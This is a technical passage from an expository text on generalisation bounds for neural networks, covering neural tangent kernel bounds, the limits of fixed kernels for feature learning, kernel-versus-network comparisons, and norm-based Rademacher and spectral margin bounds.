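This explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Training was slowest on artificial labels that they aligned with the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue.

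### From weight movement to a generalisation bound

The next step is to calculate how far the weights travel. Put the gradients at the n training inputs into the columns of a matrix Z, so that ZᵀZ is the kernel matrix H. In the linearised model, step k adds ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy to the weights. These steps form a geometric series, and because η Σₖ (I − ηH)ᵏ = H⁻¹, the total movement is ZH⁻¹y. Its squared length is

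yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y,

which is also the smallest squared RKHS norm of a function that fits the labels. For the actual network, Arora and colleagues bound the movement by √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) plus two error terms. The first is proportional to τ and the second to 1/(m^(1/4)√τ), so a smaller initialisation calls for a larger width.

Now consider all the networks whose weights lie within a total distance B of the initial ones. In the linearised model they form a ball of radius B in feature space. The trace of H∞ is n/2, so the trace bound limits their Rademacher complexity to B√(n/2)/n = B/√(2n). The true network adds terms for the neurons that switch, and these terms vanish as m grows. Setting B = √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) and doubling the complexity, as the standard theorem requires, gives

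population risk ≤ √(2yᵀH∞⁻¹y/n) + O(√(ln(n/(κ₀δ))/n)),

where κ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. The empirical risk doesn't appear because training drives it to zero. The theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1 that vanishes for a perfect prediction and changes no faster than the prediction does. For labels of ±1, the same expression bounds the error rate.

The main term equals the complexity term of the kernel margin bound with K = H∞ and a margin of 1. The new part of the proof shows that gradient descent keeps a real network close enough to the kernel machine for the older theorem to apply.

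### The test with random labels

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and a network of 10,000 hidden neurons. They replaced a growing share of the labels in both the training and test data with random ones, and trained until the loss converged. The value of √(2yᵀH∞⁻¹y/n) rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend of the test loss.

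The formula is less successful as a guarantee. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) lists its values for the original labels. On MNIST the bound was 0.05 and the loss (the absolute difference between prediction and label) was below 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 0.6 and the loss was 0.45. For a two-class problem, a bound of 0.6 on the error rate is worse than the 50% error from random guessing.

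Label noise imposes the same lower limit on this formula as on the basic kernel bound, so both exceed 1 by the time 6.7% of the labels are wrong. A label replaced by a coin flip is wrong only half the time, so the formula is vacuous by the time about 13% of the labels are random. Most of the experiment's range lies above that level.

### The conditions, and how much width they need

Besides independent draws from one distribution, the theorem assumes the following:

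- Every input has length 1, and every label lies between −1 and 1.
- No two inputs are parallel. This guarantees that κ₀ is positive, so that H∞ has an inverse.
- The initial standard deviation τ is at most of order κ₀δ/n.
- The learning rate is at most of order κ₀/n², and training runs long enough to fit the labels.
- The width is at least 1/τ² times a polynomial in n, 1/κ₀ and 1/δ.

The theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, but the companion result on training speed requires a width of order n⁷/(κ₀⁴τ²δ⁴ε²). For n = 1,000, n⁷ alone is 10²¹. The other factors increase the width further, because κ₀ can't exceed ½ and the companion result requires τ to be at most of order εδ/√n. With ε = δ = 0.1 and every hidden constant set to 1, the width is at least 10³⁵.

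Near-duplicates in the data also increase the factor 1/κ₀⁴. If two training inputs differ by an angle of θ radians, κ₀ is at most about θ/2π, so for θ = 0.01 (roughly half a degree) the factor exceeds 10¹¹.

The experiments used 10⁴ neurons, so the theorem did not apply to them. The agreement observed in them suggests that the required width reflects the proof technique more than the behaviour of networks. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Su and Yang, 2019) gives some support for this. It shows that, when the input dimension is fixed and the target is made up of finitely many eigenfunctions of the kernel's integral operator, a width of order n log n suffices for gradient descent to reduce the training error to order 1/√n. The result does not cover the error on new data.

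### Does the bound shrink with more data?

The factor 1/√n in the formula is misleading, because yᵀH∞⁻¹y also depends on n. Su and Yang object that it is unclear how the bound scales with n, and that it may not fall to zero for arbitrary labels. For random labels it does not fall to zero, because yᵀH∞⁻¹y then grows at least as fast as 2n.

A rate therefore requires an assumption about the target. Arora and colleagues prove that if yᵢ = (β·xᵢ)ᵖ for a vector β of length 1, where p is 1 or an even number, then √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) is at most 3p for every n. The main term is then at most 4.24p/√n. At n = 10,000 this is 0.04 for a linear target, 0.17 for p = 4 and 0.85 for p = 20. Sums of such functions are also learnable, and the bound on the norm of a sum is the sum of the individual bounds. The condition on p arises because the kernel for inputs with inner product c is c/4 + c·arcsin(c)/(2π), and its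 power series contains only c and even powers of c. In the lazy regime, this network can't learn odd powers above the first.

So the bound does shrink for some smooth, noise-free targets. On a real dataset, one can compute yᵀH∞⁻¹y for growing subsets and see whether it levels off, but can't know whether it would stay level with more data.

### Two points, sampled a thousand times

The bound can be very loose even for a target that is very easy to learn. Yang and Chaudhari consider a distribution with two equally likely examples, whose inputs are orthogonal and have length 1. A sample of size n contains both examples unless all n draws are the same, which has probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. If both are present, a network that fits the sample makes no errors. Otherwise it has learned nothing about the missing example, which accounts for half of the distribution. The expected gap is therefore of order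 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰¹ at n = 1,000.

Duplicate inputs are parallel, so H∞ has no inverse and the example breaks an assumption of the theorem. We can still evaluate the formula with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions where H∞ is zero. If x₁ occurs n₁ times, its block of H∞ has all entries equal to ½ and a single non-zero eigenvalue, n₁/2. With labels of ±1, the part of y in this block has squared length n₁ and lies along the corresponding eigenvector, so it contributes n₁/(n₁/2) = 2 to yᵀH∞⁻¹y. The other block also contributes 2, so the bound is √(8/n), or 0.09 at n = 1,000. Yang and Chaudhari use the kernel of linear regression in the same formula and get √(4/n), which shrinks at the same rate.

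The bound isn't vacuous here, but it converges far too slowly because, like the trace bound, it also covers functions that fit neither example. Yang and Chaudhari attribute the slow convergence to the argument's use of distances between weights instead of differences in loss. For a fixed kernel and squared loss, they derive a limit with the same quadratic form but no square root, yᵀH∞⁻¹y/(4(n − 1)), which is about 0.001 in this example. This limit applies to a leave-one-out estimate of the gap, so it isn't the same type of guarantee.

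### Deeper networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth L, with every layer trained. Their proof relies on a single pass of stochastic gradient descent through the data instead of Rademacher complexity. Each step uses one new example, so the loss on that example just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the network's current population risk. The average of these losses over all n steps estimates the average risk of the n networks, and the theorem bounds the expected error of one of these networks picked at random.

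What remains is to show that the average loss is small. Near the initial weights, a very wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the logistic loss that they minimise is almost convex. Standard results on convex optimisation then show that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best linearised network whose weights in each layer lie within R/√m of the start. The expected error rate is at most

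4 × (average logistic loss of that linearised network on S) + O(LR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

A larger R makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Choosing R just large enough to fit the labels gives a bound of order L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), up to logarithmic factors, where Θ is the deep network's NTK matrix. This is the two-layer expression multiplied by L. The inputs must again have length 1, and the required width is again of order n⁷, times a polynomial in R and L.

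### Kernels built from the training path

The tangent kernel of a real, finite-width network changes during training. One can account for this by integrating the kernel along the path the weights take, as Chen and colleagues did in 2021 for losses with a penalty on the output weights. Under a condition on the signs of the loss derivatives, the output of a finite network after gradient flow is Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1, and K is an integral of the tangent kernel over training time, weighted by the size of the loss derivative at xᵢ.

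This weighting depends on xᵢ but not on x, so K is symmetric, and therefore a valid kernel, only while the derivative has the same size for all examples. With the hinge loss, which is zero for margins above 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1, this holds only early in training. Chen and colleagues computed a bound only for this stage, using a network with 100 hidden neurons and 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, and it was close to the true loss. Their calculation also treats K as fixed in advance, as the standard theorem requires, but K depends on the training set.

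A later paper resolves both problems. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, work with the loss ℓ(w, z) on an example z = (x, y) instead of the output. Under gradient flow on the average training loss, the loss on any example z changes at the rate

dℓ(w, z)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(w, z), ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ)⟩.

Integrating from 0 to T gives ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K_T(z, zᵢ), where the loss path kernel K_T(z, zᵢ) is the integral over the path of the inner product of the loss gradients at z and zᵢ. This identity is exact for continuously differentiable networks of any width, and K_T is symmetric.

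To respect the rule that the class be fixed in advance, the 2023 paper considers the networks that gradient flow would produce from every possible training set, each with its own kernel. The class contains those for which (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K_T(zᵢ, zⱼ) is at most B². Averaging the identity over the training examples shows that this sum is just the drop in training loss, so B never needs to exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The complexity of the class is at most

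(B/n) √(sup trace K_T + Σ over i ≠ j of Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ)),

where the supremum runs over all the kernels in the class and Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is half the range over which K_T(zᵢ, zⱼ) varies among them. If every training set produced the same kernel, Δ would be zero and the expression would reduce to the trace bound.

Chen and colleagues report that their bound is 0.03 for a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell ones from sevens. For the same network, Cao and Gu's bound is 1.44 and a bound based on weight norms is 140.7, both vacuous. Both Chen and colleagues' bound and the actual generalisation gap rose as they corrupted more of the labels.

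The figure of 0.03 must describe the complexity part alone, because the confidence term of the standard theorem is already 0.13 at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Nobody can compute a supremum over all possible training sets, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with a maximum over 20 to 100 further training sets. This can only underestimate the supremum, but they used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to argue that the shortfall is small. Anyone with enough labelled images to build those sets could instead measure the error on them directly.

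For infinitely wide networks, the complexity bound simplifies to (ρB√T/n) √(Σᵢⱼ |Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|), where ρ bounds the rate at which the loss changes with the output. It contains no depth factor and no inverse matrix. But the double sum has n² terms, so for fixed T and B the bound approaches a positive constant as n grows, while the trace bound for a single fixed kernel falls as 1/√n.

A follow-up, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists three faults in the 2023 bound: the supremum is intractable, the Δ terms can add up to order n², and the calculation needs data beyond the training set. The new bound uses stability, meaning how little the trained weights change when one training example is replaced. If the change is small, different training sets give similar kernels, and the bound takes the classical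 form of a norm times the square root of a trace. One can then compute its main term from the training set alone. This term correlated well with the actual generalisation gap for ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on all of CIFAR-10.

The stability argument is strong for convex losses, where replacing one example moves the weights by an amount of order T/n. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the corresponding estimate grows exponentially with the training time T. The trace of the kernel is of order n for a fixed T, but it may differ by order eᵀ√n between two training sets. Ignoring constants, this difference is negligible only while eᵀ is well below √n, which means T well below 5.4 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. For larger T, the main term can still track the generalisation gap in experiments, but the proof no longer guarantees that it dominates the bound.

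## What a fixed kernel cannot learn

An NTK bound limits the error of a kernel machine. It applies to a network only if training leaves the network's kernel almost unchanged, and ordinary training changes it a great deal. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) report a run in which the kernel matrix's distance from its initial value peaked at 4.8 times the initial matrix's spectral norm and ended at 2.4 times that norm. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a fixed kernel can't capture feature learning.

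The 1/√m scaling of the output freezes the kernel at large width m, but under other scalings infinitely wide networks still learn features. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) mentions one such scaling, the maximal update parametrisation, which theorists designed to allow feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to calling the kernel regime "lazy" because features do evolve somewhat in it, though the paper doesn't claim that the regime beats the alternatives.

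For some targets, a kernel machine provably has a large error until the sample size n passes a threshold. Until then, every valid bound on its error must also be large, so a better proof can't help. If a trained network succeeds below the threshold, a kernel bound can't explain why.

### Counting polynomials

The NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with Gaussian initial weights doesn't change if we rotate both inputs in the same way, because rotating the weights doesn't change their distribution. The kernel therefore gives no input direction more weight than any other.

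Suppose that the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. Any function on the sphere splits into orthogonal parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The functions of pure degree k form a space of dimension

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C is the binomial coefficient. This is roughly dᵏ/k! for large d. By symmetry, a rotation-invariant kernel gives all the functions in this space the same eigenvalue.

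A kernel machine trained on n examples outputs Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a combination of n functions. Their degree-k parts span at most n of the B(d, k) dimensions. Neither the kernel nor the inputs favour any direction, so on average this span captures at most a fraction n/B(d, k) of the variance of a target of pure degree k. The limit holds even if someone who knows the target chooses the coefficients αᵢ. For d = 100 it gives:

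| Degree k | Dimension B(100, k) | dᵏ | Most variance captured, n = 1,000 | Most variance captured, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10,000 | 20% | no limit |
| 3 | 171,600 | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 29% |

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a much sharper result. Let n lie between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹ for a whole number l, at least a small power of d away from both ends. As d grows, the error of any method with a rotation-invariant kernel is at least that of the best polynomial of degree l. Kernel ridge regression attains this error, even with a penalty so small that it nearly interpolates. The error therefore falls in steps, one for each power of d. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, yet no such kernel machine beats a constant prediction until n is about d³, or a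 million examples at d = 100. This is larger than the 171,600 in the table because the theorem gives only the power of d and leaves out factors such as k!.

This is consistent with the result of Arora and colleagues that (β·x)ᵖ is learnable at a rate of 4.24p/√n in any dimension, because the target is small in high dimensions. For inputs of length 1 in 100 dimensions, β·x is typically about 0.1, and (β·x)⁴ averages 0.0003. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.17, but always predicting 0 has an average error of 0.0003. If we multiply the target by 1,000, so that its typical size is about 1, the bound grows by the same factor. It then falls below 1 only at about 3 × 10⁸ examples, the same order as d⁴ = 10⁸.

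### One neuron

The target max(0, w·x), with w of length 1, is a network with a single neuron. Ghorbani and colleagues consider targets of the form σ(w·x) and cite a proof that gradient descent on one neuron learns them from about d log d examples, under some conditions on the activation σ. For d = 100, d log d is about 460. A kernel machine still misses the part of σ above degree l, which is zero only if σ is a polynomial.

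For ReLU, the part a kernel misses is fairly small. The linear part accounts for 73% of the variance and the quadratic part for 23%, and there is no cubic part. A kernel machine trained on n examples therefore misses 27% of the variance when n is between d and d², and 3.3% when n is between d² and d⁴. At d = 100, the second range is ten thousand to a hundred million examples. So a kernel can learn a rough version of the neuron from a reasonable number of examples, but not an accurate one.

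Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove a limit on size instead of on the number of examples. They consider predictors Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(x) with r features fᵢ, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, where training sets only the weights uᵢ. Many proofs about very wide networks reduce to this case, because the neurons hardly change. For Gaussian inputs, there is a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length d² and a suitable bias such that a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

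r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d)

for some constant c > 0. If the features have the form f(Wx) for a random matrix W, as in an ordinary network, this holds for every weight vector of that length.

The tolerance of 1/50 is stricter than it looks, because rescaling the neuron so that its weight vector has length 1 changes the tolerance to 1/(50d⁴), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at d = 100. The theorem therefore rules out only very precise approximation, and a kernel machine could still get within 3.3%. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks learn low-degree polynomials through random features. This is consistent with the theorem, since low-degree polynomials can't express a neuron with such large weights.

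### A network against its own kernel

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares a two-layer ReLU network with its own NTK on a classification task. The first two coordinates of an input are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), with equal probability. The label is +1 in the first two cases and −1 in the others. The other d − 2 coordinates are independent random signs, unrelated to the label.

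The label equals |x₁| − |x₂|, which four neurons compute exactly:

max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The network minimises the logistic loss plus λ times the sum of its squared weights, where λ is very small. The theorem has two parts:

- With probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ over n ≤ d² examples, every function Σᵢ βᵢK(x, xᵢ) built from the NTK has an error rate above some positive constant.
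- The global minimiser of the regularised loss, for a network with at least four hidden neurons, has an error rate of at most a constant times √(d/n).

So the network needs on the order of d examples, while its kernel needs on the order of d². The exponent 2 agrees with the counting argument, because the label also equals the quadratic x₁² − x₂².

The second part is a margin bound. Wei and colleagues show that, as λ goes to zero, the minimiser attains the largest possible margin for its weight norm. The four-neuron solution has a margin of 1 and squared weights that sum to 8 for every d. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so the complexity term is of order √(d/n). The kernel machine uses infinitely many random neurons, very few of which point along the first two coordinates, and concentrating on those few would require a very large RKHS norm. Because margin bounds can be loose, a small margin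 wouldn't prove that the kernel machine fails. Wei and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on its error directly.

The theorem's main weakness is that it describes the global minimum of the regularised loss, which gradient descent has not been proved to find for a finite ReLU network. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks and under smoothness conditions that ReLU doesn't meet. The usual NTK convergence proofs don't apply, because they assume that the weights stay near their initial values and the regulariser pulls them away.

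### Targets that depend on a few directions

The targets above are all multi-index models, functions of the form f(x) = g(Ux), where U is a matrix with r rows and r is much smaller than d. A single-index model is the case r = 1. Learning U means finding about rd numbers, so every method needs on the order of d examples. A rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of dᵖ examples if g is a polynomial of degree p.

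Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that networks can come close to the lower figure. Their two-layer network reaches vanishing test error with d¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ examples and d²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ computing time, where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as d grows.

The proof follows the first layer while its weights are still tiny. At that stage, one gradient step multiplies each neuron's weight vector by (approximately) the matrix

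Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(0, yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The average of this matrix over the data distribution has r non-zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span the hidden directions. The other eigenvalues of Σ̂ come from sampling noise and have size √(d/n). After T steps, the noise has shrunk by a factor (d/n)^(T/2). A random initial vector has a component of only about 1/√d along each hidden direction, and the weakest of these shrinks by κ⁻ᵀ, where κ is the ratio of the largest non-zero eigenvalue to the smallest. The signal survives if n is at least of order κ²d^(1+1/T).

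With one step this gives d², as in earlier analyses, and more steps bring it down towards d. Too many steps are harmful because every neuron turns towards the strongest direction and the weaker directions disappear. The best number of steps T is about √(ln d/ln κ).

The result rests on several conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates, and the labels contain no noise.
- The link function g is a polynomial, and its degree and the number of directions r stay constant as d grows.
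- The activation is smooth and behaves like a quadratic near zero, which excludes ReLU.
- The first layer trains alone, from a very small initialisation. The second layer then trains on fresh examples.
- The average of Σ̂ has full rank r, so that every hidden direction is visible from the start. This excludes "staircase" targets, in which the network can find some directions only after it has learned others.

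The last condition depends on the loss. The fourth-degree target h₄(x₁) + h₄(x₂), where h₄ is a Hermite polynomial, produces no signal in Σ̂ under squared loss but does under the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors.

The word "near" in the paper's title refers to the limit of large d. The theorem requires n = Cκ²(ln d)²d^(1+2√(ln κ/ln d)) examples for a large constant C. With κ = 2 and C = 1, n is about 300,000 at d = 100, far above d² = 10,000, and it drops below d² only at d of about 200,000. In small experiments with a four-neuron network and a quadratic target, the number of examples needed did approach d as d grew, but the network was trained with the standard Adam optimiser instead of the theorem's two-stage procedure.

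### Networks and their kernels on images

Kernel machines classify real images quite well, but they would do poorly if the images were spread evenly in all directions. Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a kernel machine would then need roughly 784², or about 615,000, examples to learn quadratic functions. The training set is a tenth of that size, and a kernel machine trained on it could learn little beyond linear functions.

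*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reports 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the exact NTK of an 11-layer convolutional network, about five points below the same architecture at finite width, trained without batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training) or data augmentation. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes this gap as fairly large. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment reached 85.75%, also without augmentation.

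Kernels can outperform networks when data is scarce. Arora, Du and colleagues found in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2020) that a convolutional NTK beat ResNet-34 by one to three points on CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 640 training images. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), a large study on CIFAR-10, found that kernels did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. Networks seem to gain the advantage as n grows, but the comparisons at 640 and 50,000 images used different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of n. According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), leading models consistently outperform their random-kernel counterparts by substantial margins.

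A plausible account of why kernels do so well on images comes from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*. In their model, the target depends on d₀ signal directions, and the inputs vary r² times as much along these as along the others (here r is a ratio of standard deviations). The threshold for learning polynomials of degree k is then a power of an effective dimension,

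d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

instead of d. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, quadratics cost about a million examples if r = 1 but only 256 if r² = 64. At that point the kernel does as well as if it had known the signal directions in advance. The network's ability to represent the target doesn't depend on r at all.

In images, most of the variation is in the low spatial frequencies, which also largely determine the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. On the original images, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons and the kernel methods had comparable accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods' accuracy fell rapidly, and the network's fell much less. The same happened when they replaced the low frequencies with noise, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where they compared a small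 convolutional network with its NTK. A kernel bound can therefore be informative on natural images and useless on modified images that the network still classifies well. The explanation is incomplete, because on synthetic data the network's test error also rose as r fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't explain why.

The counting argument also doesn't cover the NTK of a convolutional network, which is not rotation-invariant. This kernel compares patches of neighbouring pixels, so it treats some directions differently from others. Favero shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality when the target depends on small patches, because they adapt to the target's spatial scale.

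### Letting the kernel move

A theory based on the training equation dŷ/dt = −K(t)(ŷ − y) with a changing kernel also needs an equation for K(t). One approach, the neural tangent hierarchy, expresses the change in K(t) through higher-order objects of the same type. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this hierarchy to study networks that generalise long after fitting their training data.

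Litman and Guo avoid this by taking K(t) from the training run itself. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the training outputs at the start of the run. By the end, the training outputs have changed by −Dg and the outputs on any chosen test inputs by −Gg. Both D and G are integrals of kernel values over the run. For squared loss and gradient flow, Litman and Guo prove that

(change in test outputs) = A · (change in training outputs), where A = GD⁺

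and D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D. The result is exact however far the kernel moves. If the kernel stays fixed, it reduces to ordinary kernel regression.

The proof uses the fact that the weights move only along gradients at the training inputs. A direction of error that never moves the weights therefore affects neither set of outputs, so G is zero wherever D is, and G = AD for some matrix A. The theorem requires squared loss, gradient flow and outputs that are twice differentiable in the weights. The last condition excludes ReLU networks. In an experiment with a kernel that moved far from its starting point, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

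The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise and holds for random labels as well as real ones, so we can't use it to predict whether a network will generalise. That depends on A, which we can compute only by training the network and recording its gradients at the test inputs during training. If we have the test labels, we can then measure the error directly.

Litman and Guo also show that label noise doesn't affect any test prediction if it lies in what they call the reservoir, the directions in which training reduced no loss. But the network has not fitted that noise. Their formulas imply that if training ends with zero squared loss, the whole initial error lies outside the reservoir. The reservoir therefore doesn't explain how a network that interpolates noisy labels can generalise, which requires an account of the noise that training did fit.

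Over a training time T with learning rate η and batches of b examples, a real signal moves the test predictions by an amount proportional to T, while noise moves them by at most order T/√n + √(ηT/b). The noise bound requires that replacing training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by only order 1/n. This is a strong condition, because stability estimates for neural networks grow quickly with T. The rates also come without explicit constants.

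The theory therefore doesn't give a bound that can be computed before training, as the formula with H∞ does, or a certificate in terms of n and δ afterwards. Its practical result is a training rule that updates each weight only if its squared average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the gradient's variance divided by b − 1. On a modular-division task, a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) reached 95% held-out accuracy in 5,950 steps with this rule, compared with 29,450 with AdamW, a standard optimiser.

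A more modest alternative is to describe the kernel only at the end of training. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* computes an effective dimension from the gradients at the trained weights, without assuming infinite width or small weight movement. This dimension can decrease during training, which a fixed-kernel analysis cannot show, but its final value too is available only after training.

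## Bounds from the weight norms of deep networks

A bound that allows for feature learning has to cover networks in which every layer has changed during training. The usual approach uses only the size of the weights, not how they reached their values. It calculates the Rademacher complexity of the class of all networks whose weight matrices have norms below certain limits, and puts the result into the margin bound. The limits don't have to be known in advance, because a union bound over a grid of limits covers whatever norms training produces.

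Write the network as

f(x) = W_L relu(W_{L−1} relu(⋯ relu(W₁x))),

where relu acts on each coordinate. For now, suppose that it has a single output, that every input has length at most 1, and that layer j has Frobenius norm at most Fⱼ. Weight decay penalises the squares of these norms, so they are a natural choice.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Peeling removes the layers from the Rademacher supremum one by one, starting at the output, and pays the norm of each layer it removes. Let h range over the networks that consist of the first L − 1 layers. Since W_L is a row vector, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

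E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ W_L relu(h(xᵢ)) ≤ F_L · E sup ‖(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ relu(h(xᵢ))‖.

To reach the next matrix, we have to remove the relu. The vector inside the norm has one coordinate per neuron. Its squared length is a sum over neurons, where each term is the squared length of the neuron's weights times a factor that depends only on the direction of those weights. The supremum is therefore reached by putting the layer's entire weight norm on the neuron with the largest factor, so the calculation no longer depends on the width.

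What remains is the absolute value of one neuron's sum. The contraction lemma would remove the relu for free if there were no absolute value. An absolute value is either the sum or its negative, and both have the same average supremum because the random signs are symmetric. Paying for both costs a factor of 2. Repeating this at all L − 1 activations leaves the average length of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, which is at most 1/√n by the calculation behind the trace bound. The result is

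Rad(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this bound, up to a constant, in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015), as a special case of a theorem about a family of norms. The bound doesn't depend on the width, but it doubles with each added layer even if all the norms equal 1.

The factor of 2 is generally unavoidable in a single step. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to stop the factors from multiplying. By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

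n · Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) ln E sup exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Peeling also works inside the exponential. Each step still costs a factor of 2, but the factors now sit inside the logarithm, where they add up to L ln 2. Dividing by a large λ makes this term small. A large λ also magnifies the random fluctuations of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so there is a best value in between, and it gives

Rad(F) ≤ (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n.

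| Depth L | Factor from plain peeling, 2^(L−1) | Factor from peeling inside the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 12.8 |

Even the factor √L isn't always necessary. A chain of layers with one neuron each computes the same functions as a single neuron, however long it is. Golowich and colleagues generalise this example. If the product of the Frobenius norms isn't much larger than the product of the spectral norms, then some layer must be close to a matrix of rank 1. Replacing it by that matrix reduces the signal to a single number, so everything after that layer is a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. The resulting bound doesn't depend on depth, but it shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, it is smaller than the bound with √L at n = 60,000 only for networks of about 9,000 layers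 or more.

The product of the norms is a much bigger problem than the explicit depth factor. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers matrices with r nonzero singular values, all equal to 1. Such a layer never lengthens a vector, yet its Frobenius norm is √r. With r = 10 and five layers, the product is about 316, and the number of examples needed is proportional to its square, 100,000.

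### The spectral margin bound

The spectral norm measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, so it is a more natural way to describe how a layer passes signals on. The best-known bound of this type comes from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017). For each layer, it uses the spectral norm sⱼ and the (2,1)-norm bⱼ, which is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors.

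Their proof uses covering numbers instead of peeling. The covering number N(ε) of a class is the smallest number of its members such that every member lies within ε of one of them, where distance is measured between the vectors of outputs on the n training inputs.

Maurey's sparsification lemma bounds ln N(ε) for a single layer. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs on the n examples, and let A be a weight matrix with (2,1)-norm at most b. The layer's output ZAᵀ is a weighted average of simple matrices, each with one non-zero column that is a rescaled column of Z. If we draw k of these at random according to their weights, their average is typically within b‖Z‖/√k of ZAᵀ, where ‖Z‖ is the Frobenius norm. So k = b²‖Z‖²/ε² draws are enough for an error of ε. If no layer has more than m inputs or outputs, there are at most 2m² simple matrices, hence at most (2m²)ᵏ averages, and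 ln N(ε) is at most about (b²‖Z‖²/ε²) ln(2m²).

Next comes an induction over the layers. Replace the first weight matrix by its nearest cover element, compute the layer's output from that, cover the second matrix for these new inputs, and so on. An error of εⱼ in layer j grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. The inputs to layer j are at most s₁⋯s_{j−1} times as large as the data. The cover of the whole network has as many members as the covers of the layers multiplied together, so their logarithms add. Distributing the total error ε among the layers in the best way gives

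ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖² ln(2m²)/ε²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · (Σⱼ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))³,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. The odd exponents come from this optimisation.

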